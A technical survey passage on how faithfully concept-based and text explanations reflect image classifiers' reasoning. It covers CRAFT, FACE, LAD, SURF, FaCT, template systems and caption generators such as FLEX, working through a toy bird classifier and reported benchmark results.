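*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) factorises the features of image crops into parts. It selects images by the classifier's prediction, not their true label, so the parts can also explain mistakes. For example, a ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". The two most influential parts responded to dirt and to ski trousers, which people often wear to clear snow. People name each part by looking at the crops where it is strongest.

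Some parts are hard to name because the network has already merged several things by the last layers. For these, the method takes the 10% of crops that contain the most of the part and factorises their features again at an earlier layer to split them into finer groups. When people were asked whether a crop belonged with the original group or the finer one, they chose the finer one about 75% of the time.

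CRAFT ranks the parts by how much the output depends on them. It multiplies each part's strength by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the features, runs the rest of the classifier and records the output $Y$. The total Sobol index of part $j$ is

$$S_j=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid M_{\sim j})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)},$$

where $M_{\sim j}$ stands for the random multipliers of all the other parts. This is the share of the variation that would remain if every part except $j$ stayed fixed. For the toy bird in foliage, $Y=3.5M_1+2M_2-2.5$, so the marks get an index of $3.5^2/(3.5^2+2^2)=0.75$ and foliage gets 0.25. The index therefore understates the shortcut, which supplies 36% of the positive points. It also has no sign. A part that lowered the score by 2 would get 0.25 as well, so an explanation that says "because of" a part needs the contribution in addition to the index.

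CRAFT's explanations helped people predict a classifier's behaviour, which is one proposed meaning of faithfulness. After studying examples from a classifier that separates huskies from wolves, participants who saw CRAFT's explanations predicted the classifier's labels on new images with about 94% accuracy, compared with 62% for those who saw no explanations. The best heatmap method reached about 82%. On a harder task with two kinds of fox, however, Fel and colleagues found that CRAFT did no better than no explanation, and the heatmaps didn't clearly help either.

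### FACE: matching the prediction too

ICE and CRAFT find their parts without using the last layer. NMF treats an error of 0.2 in the crown feature the same as an error of 0.2 in the cheek-patch feature, but the first changes classifier A's score by 0.6 and the second by only 0.1. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, add the prediction to what the factorisation has to match:

$$\min_{U\ge0,\;W\ge0}\ \tfrac12\lVert A-UW^{\top}\rVert^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,\hat p),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,\hat p)=\sum_c p_c\log\frac{p_c}{\hat p_c}.$$

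Here $p$ is the classifier's probabilities for the original features, and $\hat p$ is its probabilities for the rebuilt ones. The added term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two agree and bounds their total difference by $\sum_c|p_c-\hat p_c|\le\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. The setting $\lambda$ balances this term against the rest of the loss.

A ResNet-34 correctly labelled every original image of the class "train" in the COCO image collection. It kept that label for only 40% of the images after CRAFT's reconstruction, but for all of them after FACE's. However, FACE reconstructs the features themselves less accurately, with an error on ImageNet of 0.497, compared with 0.451 for CRAFT and 0.296 for ICE.

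For a classifier that recognises grey hair, CRAFT emphasised the hair, ICE the forehead and FACE other features of the face. Bhusal and colleagues take this to mean that the network relies on the face. That is plausible, since faces show age, but the disagreement doesn't establish which method is right. The added term also doesn't remove the ambiguity in the toy example, because both factorisations rebuild the features exactly and so have a divergence of zero, whether or not foliage is a separate part.

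### Insertion and deletion

To compare such methods, researchers remove the parts in order of importance. Bhusal and colleagues subtract them from the rebuilt features one after another and track the classifier's accuracy. Their concept deletion score is the area above the resulting curve, so it is close to 1 if accuracy collapses after the first few removals. For concept insertion they start from blank features, add the parts back in the same order, and take the area under the curve. (Fel and colleagues plot the deletion curve itself, so in their graphs lower is better.)

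For the toy bird in foliage, removing the two marks lowers A's score from 3.0 to −0.5, and the label changes at once. If a ranking put foliage first, the first removal would leave a score of 1.0, and the label would not change. On ten ImageNet classes, FACE had a deletion score of 0.891, compared with 0.752 for CRAFT and 0.484 for ICE.

In all three methods, people name the parts after the algorithm has found them. Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), by Akash and colleagues, starts with the names instead. It takes $U$ from CLIP's maps of named phrases and fits only $W$. A column for "maple neck" therefore keeps its name across all photographs of electric guitars, whereas an unnamed part may highlight the neck in one picture and the body in the next. Fitting takes 0.03 seconds per class, compared with 2.6 for FACE, although preparing CLIP's maps takes several seconds more.

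They tested the methods on a ResNet-34 and 500 ImageNet classes, with 25 parts per class:

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Labels kept after reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAD | 0.973 | 0.902 | 100% |
| FACE | 0.952 | 0.939 | 99.8% |
| CRAFT | 0.918 | 0.808 | 97.6% |
| ICE | 0.907 | 0.545 | 99.7% |

LAD scores best on insertion and FACE on deletion. Akash and colleagues argue that FACE leads because it can use any direction that affects the prediction, including ones nobody could name. With 50 phrases per class, LAD's deletion score rises to 0.953, but the explanation is longer.

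They then removed the language anchor by letting the algorithm learn $U$ as well. The rebuilt features kept every label, and insertion fell only to 0.942, but deletion fell from 0.902 to 0.507. They conclude that language steers the factorisation towards directions the classifier uses. CLIP's maps clearly help here, since plain NMF on the same features finds parts whose removal matters much less. But FACE scores 0.939 without any language, so a high score doesn't require named parts.

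The scores also don't test whether the names are right, since swapping the phrases "maple neck" and "tuning pegs" between two columns would leave every number in the table unchanged. The evidence for the names comes from the heatmaps, in which "maple neck" falls on the neck of one guitar after another. This is reassuring because CLIP plays no part in explaining a new image, so the fit could in principle put "maple neck" anywhere.

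LAD displays a percentage next to each concept, which a reader could easily mistake for its share of the logit. It is a share of the reconstruction,

$$\hat c_k=\frac{\lVert u_k\rVert\,\lVert w_k\rVert}{\sum_j\lVert u_j\rVert\,\lVert w_j\rVert},$$

where $u_k$ lists the strengths of concept $k$ across the image. In the toy example the marks get 59% and foliage 41%. The last layer's weights don't appear in the formula, so foliage would still get 41% if its weight were zero. ICE's formula provides a better number at almost no cost, namely the strength times $w_k\cdot\omega_c$.

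Results outside everyday photographs were mixed. On photographs of the retina, LAD's deletion score was 0.954, well above FACE's 0.863. On skin lesions it was only 0.418, although this still beat the other methods. The score may have been low because phrases such as "irregular shape" mostly highlighted the edge of the lesion in the heatmaps, and removing them left the texture inside unchanged. On a vision transformer, deletion was 0.02 and insertion 0.98. Such a network computes its label from a separate summary vector, but LAD edited only the features of the image patches, so the summary vector kept most of the information used for classification. The high insertion score is probably as uninformative as the low deletion score, because the classifier may not have needed the inserted concepts.

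### What removal can't measure

Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, argue that deletion is not a sound test of faithfulness. First, it is unclear how to delete a concept, since setting its strength to zero may leave traces of it elsewhere or damage concepts that should have stayed. Second, the edited features may be unlike any the classifier computes from a real image. A highly nonlinear model can behave unpredictably on such features, so a drop in accuracy may have little to do with how it treats ordinary images. Earlier work showed that someone can alter a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs to hide its dependence on a feature it uses on real ones.

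Their second reason is strongest for deletions in the image or in early layers. At the last layer, the logit is a weighted sum, so removing a part lowers it by exactly that part's contribution, however odd the remaining features are. The first reason applies wherever the deletion is made. In the toy example, removing a part that combines the crown and the cheek patch cannot delete the crown alone.

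Deletion tests also give high scores to parts that combine several concepts. Suppose a method returns a single part for the bird in foliage, $(1,1,1)$. Removing it leaves nothing, so the label changes immediately, and adding it back immediately restores the label. The deletion and insertion scores are both as high as possible, although the explanation no longer distinguishes the bird from the background. A high score is therefore more convincing when the parts are also narrow, which researchers have to check by other means.

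### SURF: a surrogate that a reader could compute

Other evaluations measure fidelity without deleting anything, using a surrogate to get from the concepts back to the classifier's output. Kumar and Ahuja object that these surrogates perform computations that no reader of the explanation could. ICE's evaluation rebuilds thousands of features and runs the original last layer on them. ConceptSHAP, another method for discovering concepts, trains a two-layer network with about a million weights to rebuild the features. Neither uses the importance scores shown to the reader, so those scores could be wrong without affecting the result.

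Their alternative, Surrogate Faithfulness or SURF, multiplies each concept's strength by its stated importance and adds up the products:

$$\hat F_c(x)=\sum_k \alpha_{ck}\,q_{ck}(x).$$

Here $q_{ck}(x)$ is the strength of the $k$-th concept for class $c$, and $\alpha_{ck}$ is the importance that the explanation assigns to it. There is nothing to train. SURF then measures the error over all $C$ classes and $n$ images, once in logits and once in probabilities:

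$$\mathrm{MAE}=\frac{1}{nC}\sum_{x,c}\big|F_c(x)-\hat F_c(x)\big|,\qquad \mathrm{EMD}=\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{x,c}\big|p_c(x)-\hat p_c(x)\big|.$$

The first error weights all classes equally, so it also reflects errors in the less likely ones. The second ranges from 0 to 1 and depends mainly on the most likely classes.

To check the measures, Kumar and Ahuja built explanations whose quality they knew. They started with a perfect explanation, which takes its concepts and importances directly from the weights of the last layer. They then replaced the importances with random numbers, and finally the concepts too. If a measure is sound, its score should get worse at each step. The classifier was a ResNet-50 trained on Caltech-101, a set of object photographs in about 100 categories.

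| Measure | Perfect | Random importances | All random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptSHAP's surrogate, labels matched | 9.0% | 9.0% | 97.6% |
| ICE's surrogate, labels matched | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| SURF, labels matched | 100% | 97.5% | 1.3% |
| SURF, error in probabilities | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

By ConceptSHAP's measure, a completely random explanation was far better than a perfect one. A network with a million weights can evidently recover the label from random concepts, just as a learned last layer can work with concepts named after random strings. The network's logits were very wrong, though, and a version trained to match the logits scored about 6% in all three cases. ICE's measure doesn't use the importances, so randomizing them didn't change it. In the third row, the labels still matched 97.5% of the time with random importances, even though the probabilities were almost as wrong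 as they could be, so label agreement is a weak test.

The check favours SURF somewhat. It defines the perfect explanation as the one that SURF's formula converts back into the last layer, so that explanation was certain to get a perfect SURF score. For classifier A, it consists of a single concept, the direction $(0.82, 0.14, 0.55)$, with an importance of 3.64. This concept reproduces the classifier's score exactly, apart from the constant, but it mixes the crown, the cheek patch and foliage and has no name. Kumar and Ahuja acknowledge this limit and recommend always reporting SURF with a test of whether people can understand the concepts.

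They then used SURF on seven methods that discover concepts automatically, with five concepts per class. None came close to zero error. On Caltech-101, ICE matched 98.9% of the labels but had an error of 0.628 in the probabilities, and CRAFT matched 90.6% with an error of 0.878. Sparse autoencoders did best, matching 99.2% of the labels with an error of 0.195. On a network that estimates people's ages from photographs, the sparse autoencoder's explanations were off by 3.67 years on average. Using more concepts barely helped several methods, including ICE and CRAFT, and sometimes made them worse.

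One likely cause is that ICE and CRAFT find the concepts for each class using only images of that class. SURF requires a logit for every class on every image, so it applies the "cardinal" concepts to photographs of chairs, which they were not fitted to. CRAFT may also do badly because its importances are Sobol indices, which are shares of variance, not weights in a sum. One could object that CRAFT was never presented as a way to predict logits. Kumar and Ahuja would presumably reply that a reader who sees strengths and importances will combine them in roughly this way and get the wrong output.

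SURF works only at the final linear layer, where a weighted sum is the right form for an explanation. At an earlier layer, even a perfect explanation might not be a weighted sum. The benchmark also leaves out FACE and LAD, so LAD has high insertion and deletion scores but no SURF score.

### Minimal sets of concepts

Removing concepts one at a time can miss cases where the label depends on a combination of them. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) define explanations as sets of concepts. Let $\hat y(K)$ be the label after erasing every concept outside the set $K$.

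- An abductive explanation is a set $K$ that is enough to keep the label. The label stays the same for $K$ and for every larger set that includes $K$, and no smaller subset of $K$ has this property.
- A contrastive explanation is a set whose erasure can change the label, again with no smaller subset that would do.

For the toy bird with both marks against open sky, the crown alone is enough to keep the label in classifier A, and erasing it changes the label. The same is true of the cheek patch in classifier B, so the sets distinguish the two classifiers. If each mark had a weight of 1.75, keeping the label would require both, and erasing either would change the label.

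A vocabulary of 300 concepts has $2^{300}$ subsets, too many to check. Canizales and colleagues assume that restoring a concept never moves the prediction away from the original label. With this assumption, one run of the last layers is enough to test a set. The assumption fails if a concept counts against the class, as a yellow belly might count against "cardinal". They report evidence that it mostly holds for their models.

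The definitions still depend on erasure, and the researchers tried three kinds. The first makes the features perpendicular to the vectors of the erased concepts while preserving the scores of the other concepts. The second rewrites the features as a short list of concepts and leaves out the erased ones. The third, LEACE, changes the features as little as possible so that no linear classifier can detect the concept. None was consistently better than the others. The researchers dropped the second method for one network because rewriting the features often changed the label before anything had been erased.

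A single image can have hundreds of minimal explanations. For photographs that one network correctly labelled "cat", one search found an average of 714 sets of concepts per image that were each enough to keep the label. Showing only one of them requires a choice that the classifier doesn't determine. The same sets often recur across images, though. For most image groups in the study, ten or fewer sets covered every image in the group, and sets of one or two concepts covered the most images.

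Some of the common sets make little sense. When CLIP was used as a classifier, the most frequent explanations for satellite pictures of farmland included "fairy" and "coal", and those for ships included the set "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea". The researchers interpret irrelevant concepts as signs of spurious reasoning. But the vector for "sausage" may represent something else, such as a long rounded shape, in which case the set could meet the formal definition exactly and still be mislabeled.

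### FaCT: building the parts into the classifier

All of these methods let the classifier compute its label without the concepts, then estimate how much each concept matters. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) instead makes the concepts part of the computation. It inserts a sparse autoencoder between two layers of a trained network, whose weights stay fixed. The later layers receive only the features that the autoencoder rebuilds from its concepts, so no information can bypass the concepts. This lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than three percentage points.

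The network has to be of a special kind called B-cos. Its layers have no constants, and each unit with weights $w$, scaled to length 1, computes

$$(w\cdot x)\,\lvert\cos(w,x)\rvert^{B-1},$$

where $\cos(w,x)$ measures how well the input lines up with the weights and $B$ is a fixed number. For any given input, the cosine is just a number that rescales the weights, so the unit acts as a weighted sum. A stack of such layers does too. FaCT can therefore write each logit as a sum of concept contributions, even when the concepts come from an early layer, and write each concept's strength as a sum over pixels.

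Unlike in CRAFT, all classes share the same concepts, which helps explain why a network mistakes one class for another. When a network labelled a basketball picture "volleyball", concepts for balls, jerseys and bare limbs contributed to both logits, while other concepts supported only one of them. In deletion tests, the logit fell faster when concepts were deleted in order of their contributions than in order of their Sobol indices. At one early layer, accuracy collapsed after a few deletions, because a small group of concepts contributed to every decision.

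Contributions that sum exactly to the output can still differ from the effect of removing an input. For example, a B-cos unit with $B=2$, weights 0.6 and 0.8, and two inputs that both equal 1 has contributions of 0.59 and 0.79, which add up to the output of 1.39 (up to rounding). Setting the second input to zero lowers the output to 0.36, a drop of 1.03 instead of 0.79, because the cosine changes as well. In an ordinary linear last layer, the drop would equal the contribution.

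FaCT requires a B-cos network, so the owner of an ordinary classifier would have to switch to one. Its concepts also start without names. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues show that an existing CLIP-based labelling tool can supply them, picking the best of three suggestions for each concept. The tool named the ball concept "balls" and the jersey concept "jerseys", but it called the concept for bare limbs "flexible".

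## Turning concept scores into sentences with templates

The methods so far return a score for each concept, such as 3 for "red crown" and 0.5 for "black cheek patch". Most people would rather read a sentence. The simplest way to produce one is to fill in a template, a sentence with empty slots for a class name and some concept names.

### Filling the slots

An engineer has to write the template and the rules for filling it. The rules pick a number to represent each concept, drop concepts below a threshold, put the rest in order and insert their names.

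For the toy bird with a red crown and a black cheek patch against open sky, a parallel head might return concept scores of 0.97 for the crown, 0.94 for the cheek patch and 0.02 for a yellow belly. With a threshold of 0.5, the sentence mentions the crown and the cheek patch. The rules could instead use concept contributions, which in classifier A are 3 for the crown and 0.5 for the cheek patch. If a concept must contribute at least a fifth of the positive points to be included, the sentence mentions only the crown.

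| Template | Numbers used | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This is a cardinal with …" | concept scores | "a red crown and a black cheek patch" | "a red crown and a black cheek patch" |
| "The classifier chose 'cardinal' mainly because of …" | contributions | "a red crown" | "a black cheek patch" |

Concept scores support only the first sentence, since the second also needs the weights of the last layer. But an engineer could still fill the "because" template with concept scores alone, and the result would read just as well.

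### What "because" adds to a list

A list of concepts is true if the bird has them, but "because" claims more. McHugh (2023), in *Causation and Modality*, analyzes "because" as a combination of difference-making, sufficiency and production (roughly, a chain leading from cause to effect). According to *Exhaustification in the semantics of cause and because* (2023), understanding the word involves comparing the case where the cause is present, and the effect has to follow, with the case where it is absent, and the effect might not. For "because of a red crown", this comparison gives the first two claims below, and readers will usually assume the third.

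- The classifier used the crown. Without it, A's score falls from 1.0 to −2.0 and the label changes.
- The crown was enough. Without the cheek patch, A's score is still 0.5 and the label stays.
- Nothing important is missing. The crown supplies 86% of the positive points.

All three hold for classifier A. For B the first fails, because the label stays the same when the crown is gone.

The comparison also depends on what stays fixed. McHugh imagines a bank that requires 2,000 in savings and three years of higher education. It turns down an applicant who has the education but no savings, and the manager says the lack of savings was the reason. The applicant objects that they spent the savings on college, so if they had kept the money, they would have lacked the education and the bank would still have refused. They disagree because the manager holds the education fixed, while the applicant lets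 it change with the savings.

The same ambiguity affects birds. A real bird without a red crown would probably belong to another species and lack the cheek patch too. If both marks are missing, B's label also changes, so "because of a red crown" seems true of B even though B barely uses crowns. An explanation of the classifier should therefore hold the other features fixed.

The rules for filling a template can make each of the three claims false. For example, a rule that selects concepts by a score threshold includes any clearly visible concept, even one with a weight of zero, so the claim that the classifier used that concept can be false.

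A sentence that leaves out negative evidence can wrongly claim that the features it names are enough for the label. Suppose classifier A had a fourth feature, a yellow belly, with a weight of −0.8. A bird with a red crown, a cheek patch and a yellow belly against open sky would score 0.2, a probability of 0.55. A template that prints only the largest positive contribution would give "because of a red crown". But the same bird without the cheek patch would score −0.3 and get a different label, so the crown wasn't enough.

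A limited vocabulary affects the third claim. If the classifier uses the foliage around a bird as a shortcut and "foliage" isn't on the concept list, no choice of threshold, order or wording will make the sentence mention it. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* calls the coverage and relevance of concept lists a common challenge in this research.

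### ExAID: skin lesions

In *ExAID*, Lucieri, Bajwa and colleagues (2022) built a template system for a network that distinguishes melanoma, a skin cancer, from ordinary moles. The system's concepts are signs that dermatologists look for in magnified photographs, such as streaks, irregular dots and globules, and a blue-whitish veil. For each sign, the researchers fitted a linear probe 200 times and averaged the resulting directions to get a concept activation vector.

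For a new photograph, the system uses two thresholds to sort each concept score into absent, moderate evidence or strong evidence. It then uses the sign of the derivative of the predicted class along the concept's vector to determine whether the concept raises or lowers the prediction. Concepts that lower the prediction go after the word "despite".

Reporting evidence against a label is useful. In one example, the network wrongly labelled a lesion as an ordinary mole, and the text listed streaks, irregular dots and globules, and a blue-whitish veil as evidence against that label. A template that printed only supporting evidence would have left these out. Lucieri and colleagues expect such evidence to make a doctor look again, which seems right.

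However, the text uses only the direction of a concept's influence, because the researchers had no meaningful scale for its size. In the toy example every derivative is positive, so classifiers A and B would get the same sentence, reporting strong evidence for both marks. "Strong" describes how clearly the probe detects a mark, but a doctor could easily take it to mean that the mark weighed heavily in the diagnosis.

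Lucieri and colleagues evaluated the text by measuring how well the probes detect concepts and by looking at examples. On test photographs from the collections used for training, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, ranged from 59% for regression structures to 79% for pigment networks. On two other collections it was between 50% and 57%, although the classifier itself was 78% and 90% accurate on them. They attributed most of this to different annotation standards and to artefacts in the images. On unfamiliar photographs, the sentence is therefore often wrong about the lesion, whether or not it is faithful to the classifier. None of these measurements tests whether the network relied on the concepts, and the researchers left a study with medical experts for later.

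*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) describes a later system with a firmer basis for "because". The system diagnoses melanoma when it detects at least two signs, and the text lists the signs it detected. If it detects three, they explain the diagnosis together, but removing any one of them would leave the diagnosis unchanged. In the study, 116 clinicians diagnosed lesions without help, then with the system's diagnoses, and finally with the explanations as well.

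### From influential neurons to text

Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek (2024), in *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification*, start from the classifier's own neurons, so nobody has to draw up a concept list. They use layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network. Neuron $i$ receives the relevance

$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j,$$

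where $z_{ij}$ is the neuron's activation times its weight to neuron $j$ in the next layer. In classifier A, ignoring the constant, the crown would get 86% of the relevance and the cheek patch 14%.

The pipeline keeps the ten most relevant neurons. MILAN, a captioning tool, describes each one from the training images that activate it most, and a three-by-three grid records where in the photograph it was active. GPT-4 then turns a structured list of these descriptions and positions into a paragraph. The list leaves out the relevance values, so with only two marks to report, A and B would again get the same concepts, though perhaps in a different order.

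The researchers ran three tests with annotators to check the text against the classifier, a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. In the first, annotators covered the parts of the image that the text gave as reasons, up to half the area. In the second, they left only those parts visible. In the third, they read the text and chose up to five neurons from a list of MILAN's descriptions, and the researchers switched those neurons off. The table shows how often the label changed, compared with the results for an image captioner (SAT) and a system that answers questions about images and explains its answers (NLX-GPT).

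| Source of the text | Reasons covered | Only the reasons visible | Chosen neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 88% | 66% | 66% |
| NLX-GPT | 60% | 84% | 19% |
| SAT | 50% | 80% | 20% |

The results for covering suggest that the classifier used many of the regions in the text. But the label also changed in two thirds of cases when only those regions were visible, so they were often not enough. (White rectangles can disturb a network in their own right, which could inflate both figures.)

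The neuron test favours the pipeline because its text is made from the same MILAN phrases that appear on the list, so an annotator could find the right neurons by matching words. This would work even if MILAN had described a neuron wrongly, because the same wrong phrase would appear in both the text and the list. The test does show that the selected neurons matter and that a reader can identify them from the text. A fairer baseline would be text about randomly chosen neurons, worded in the same way.

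Ten readers, half of them with publications on explainable AI, also rated the texts from 1 to 5. The pipeline's texts averaged 3.07 for how convincing they were, compared with 2.25 for NLX-GPT and 2.08 for SAT. Readers found them harder to understand than the captions. Wojciechowski and colleagues point out that even the question about understanding the model's decision measures a reader's opinion, not faithfulness.

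Annotators then checked GPT-4's wording against the structured list. They found added information in 8% of texts and important omissions in 44%, and judged 58% acceptable overall. With Llama 3 70B, they found added information in 46% of texts but again judged 58% acceptable.

Some of the omissions are deliberate. The prompt includes instructions to drop detected objects that don't fit the class, such as "animal heads" for "dentist", and never to mention doing so. This makes the text more convincing, but it removes the evidence most likely to reveal that the classifier relies on something strange. GPT-4 also explained away odd concepts that it kept. For "volcano", it wrote that a detected gusher of water "could be interpreted as lava".

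*LLEXICORP* (Kůr, Bajger and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar pipeline but keeps the relevance values in the text. For a photograph that the network labelled "American chameleon", GPT-4o's summary gives 41% to "lizards" and 21% to "elongated green leaves or stems". The leaves are a real counterpart to the foliage in the toy example, and they could appear because the concepts came from the network's filters. But the percentages for the five listed concepts add up to 100, so they are probably shares among those five only, and a reader can't tell how much the other filters contributed. The summary also describes the leaves as the animal's natural habitat, which makes the network's reliance on the background seem reasonable.

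The evaluation measured only readers' opinions. Twenty-one volunteers judged explanations of eight images, and in 75% of their answers they agreed that the summary helped them understand the prediction.

### Checking a language model's wording

A template can print only the names on its list, so it can't invent a concept. But it words weak and strong evidence the same way, so a reader of "because of a red crown and a black cheek patch" can't tell that one mark contributed six times as much as the other. An engineer can add rules for "mainly" and "slightly", but has to write each one in advance. A language model can qualify its statements more freely, but it can also get them wrong.

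Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, measured how often language models get the direction of a feature's influence wrong when they work from tables of SHAP values, which estimate how much each input feature raised or lowered a prediction. Five models explained unfavourable decisions about credit, promotion and education. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the right direction for 98.6% of the main features, and GPT-4o mini for 71.2%. Of the errors in direction, 86% turned a favourable feature into a reason for the refusal. In one dataset, having one to five years of work experience always counted in the employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases. The researchers call such statements plausible falsehoods.

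Some texts also gave reasons that the classifier could not have used. The classifier that predicted students' results had no access to their health, and the prompt stated this. When the prompt described a student's health as bad, GPT-4o mini mentioned it in 44% of texts, compared with 2% when the same students' health was described as good. Nearly half of the mentions claimed that health affected the outcome. A template filled from the SHAP table could not have produced this error.

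Software can catch many of these errors. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026), a language model extracts the rank, direction and value of each feature from a finished text. Simple rules compare these with the SHAP table, and the writing model revises the text. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both roles, the number of texts with errors fell from 30 in 100 to 3. Adding another agent to improve the flow of the text made the ranking less accurate on four of the five datasets. The checker also sometimes misread a correct text and reported an error. Using a majority vote of five models to address this improved the results for four of the five writing models. Vague wording can still pass the check, since a text that doesn't state a feature's value counts as correct.

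Other systems check different properties. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) compares statements in generated text with stored values. It confirmed 59 of 68 statements about which inputs mattered. *NEURON* (2026), which explains clinical predictions, measures how much of the total SHAP attribution its text covers. The text covered 94%, which is some evidence that it leaves little out.

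These checks compare the text with the table of scores. He and Martens assume the table is faithful to the classifier. If someone gave the checker A's contributions for a decision made by B, it would approve "mainly because of a red crown".

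## Text generators attached to a fixed classifier

Some systems feed the classifier's hidden features into a text generator, which produces a sentence word by word. When a language model instead puts a table of scores into words, software can compare the text with the table, but these systems have no table. Whether the sentence reflects the classifier's reasons depends on what the generator receives and what its training rewards.

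### A sentence from features and a label

Hendricks and colleagues built an early generator of this kind for the CUB bird dataset, to justify labels rather than to explain the network. Its image input is 8,192 features from the layer before the logits of a bird classifier with 84% accuracy. Two recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and carry a summary forward, turn these features into text. The first takes the previous word as input. The second combines the first network's output with the image features and a vector for the predicted species, and returns a probability for each possible next word.

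The training loss has two terms. The first, the relevance loss, is the usual one for image captions:

$$L_R=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\sum_{t}\log p(w_{t+1}\mid w_{0:t},I,C).$$

Here $w_{0:t}$ are the first words of a sentence that a person wrote about image $I$, $C$ is the bird's species, and $N$ is the number of examples. The loss is small when the generator gives a high probability to the word the person wrote next.

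The second term rewards sentences that identify the species. The generator samples a sentence $\tilde w$, and a separate text classifier reads it and estimates the probability of the correct species from the words alone. This probability, $R=p(C\mid\tilde w)$, is the reward. Choosing a word is a discrete step, so nobody can differentiate the reward directly. The researchers use the identity

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[R(\tilde w)]=\mathbb{E}\big[R(\tilde w)\,\nabla\log p(\tilde w)\big],$$

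which amounts to making each sampled sentence more likely in proportion to its reward. The text classifier is fairly weak. It names the right species for only 22% of new human sentences, probably because "a white bird with grey wings" fits many species.

The researchers compared the full generator with versions that lacked some of its parts. CIDEr scores a sentence by the phrases it shares with human descriptions of the same photograph, giving more weight to rare phrases. For the species rank, they compared each sentence with the human sentences for all 200 species and recorded where the correct species ranked. Two experienced birdwatchers also ranked the five sentences for each of 91 photographs.

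| What the generator uses | CIDEr (higher is better) | Rank of correct species (of 200) | Birdwatchers' average rank (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 43.8 | 15.8 | 2.92 |
| Image only | 42.0 | 24.4 | 3.11 |
| Image and label | 44.7 | 17.7 | 2.97 |
| Image and reward | 51.9 | 19.8 | 3.22 |
| Image, label and reward | 56.7 | 13.1 | 2.78 |

The generator in the first row never receives the photograph, so it gives every bird of a species the same sentence. Its sentences were still slightly closer to human descriptions of individual photographs than the image-only generator's were, and the birdwatchers preferred them. Most of what people write about one cardinal is true of cardinals in general, so a generator can do well by learning a stock description for each label.

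### Why birds of one species get the same sentence

A generator that receives the image can still learn to describe the species rather than the photograph. If nine in ten photographs of a species show a streaked crown, a generator that always mentions the streaks will be right nine times in ten. The reward also encourages this, because $p(C\mid\tilde w)$ doesn't depend on the image, so the same sentence earns the highest reward for every bird of the species. Only the relevance loss encourages the generator to include details of a particular photograph.

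Wickramanayake and colleagues show two photographs of Le Conte's sparrow for which the generator wrote the same sentence about black streaks on the crown, although the streaks are visible in only one. Hendricks and colleagues saw the label's influence when they supplied the wrong one. With the label "painted bunting", a photograph of a cliff swallow got a sentence about a red belly and a blue head, which the bird doesn't have, and a photograph of a Baltimore oriole got the same sentence as a real painted bunting. The photograph also has some influence, since the generator mentioned a downy woodpecker's red spot for a photograph that showed it and left it out for one that didn't.

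Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Grounding Visual Explanations*, tried to fix the false details with a second model, the phrase critic. They sample 100 sentences from the original generator for each photograph and cut them into phrases such as "red beak". An existing model, trained on other images, looks for each phrase in the photograph and returns a box and a score. The critic combines the phrases, boxes and scores into one relevance score for the sentence. To train it, the researchers took true sentences and changed some of the details, for example turning a "red head" into a "black head". The loss for each pair is

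$$\max(0,\;S_{\text{false}}-S_{\text{true}}+1),$$

so the true sentence has to score at least one point higher. For a new photograph, they discard clumsy sentences and keep the one with the highest relevance score.

Online workers checked the results for 2,000 photographs. Every phrase was correct in 62% of the sentences chosen with the critic, compared with 52% for the original generator. One incorrect sentence described a bird's beak as red, when the beak was black and the bird was holding a red fruit.

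The critic makes the sentence more accurate about the bird but doesn't connect it to the classifier's reasons. For a bird with a red crown and a black cheek patch, the toy classifiers A and B have the same hidden features and return the same label, so the generator would produce the same 100 sentences for both. The critic takes only phrases and image regions as input, so it would select the same sentence for both. The system's contrastive sentences have the same problem. An example is the explanation that a cardinal is not a scarlet tanager because it lacks black wings. The system finds such phrases by looking for marks of the other species that fit the photograph badly, but the classifier might give black wings no weight.

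### FLEX: adding the classifier's gradients

FLEX, the system of Wickramanayake and colleagues, uses the classifier's gradients to steer the text towards features that affect the prediction. A convolutional network's layers consist of feature maps, each a grid showing where in the image one feature is active. For feature map $k$, with value $a^k_{ij}$ at position $(i,j)$ and $Z$ positions in all, FLEX averages the gradient of the predicted class's score:

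$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial F_c}{\partial a^k_{ij}}.$$

A softmax turns these weights into shares, and FLEX keeps the smallest set of maps whose shares add up to more than 80%. It does the same in every convolutional layer.

The maps have no names, so FLEX matches them to nouns and adjectives from the human descriptions of the training photographs. The match between a word $w$ and a feature $v$ is

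$$\text{score}(w,v)=\frac{2\times\text{times they occur together}}{\text{times }w\text{ occurs}+\text{times }v\text{ occurs}}.$$

If "crown" occurs 100 times, the feature occurs 80 times, and they occur together 60 times, the score is $120/180=0.67$. Each feature takes the word with the highest score. If people always mention the crown and the cheek patch in the same descriptions, both words get the same score, even for a feature that responds only to the crown. A concept vector fitted on photographs where two marks always occur together has the same weakness.

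For a new prediction, FLEX starts with the most important maps in the last convolutional layer, uses gradients to find which maps in the layer below feed them, and repeats this step down to the first layer. The words matched to all these maps form a set $D_r$, which is meant to describe what the classifier used.

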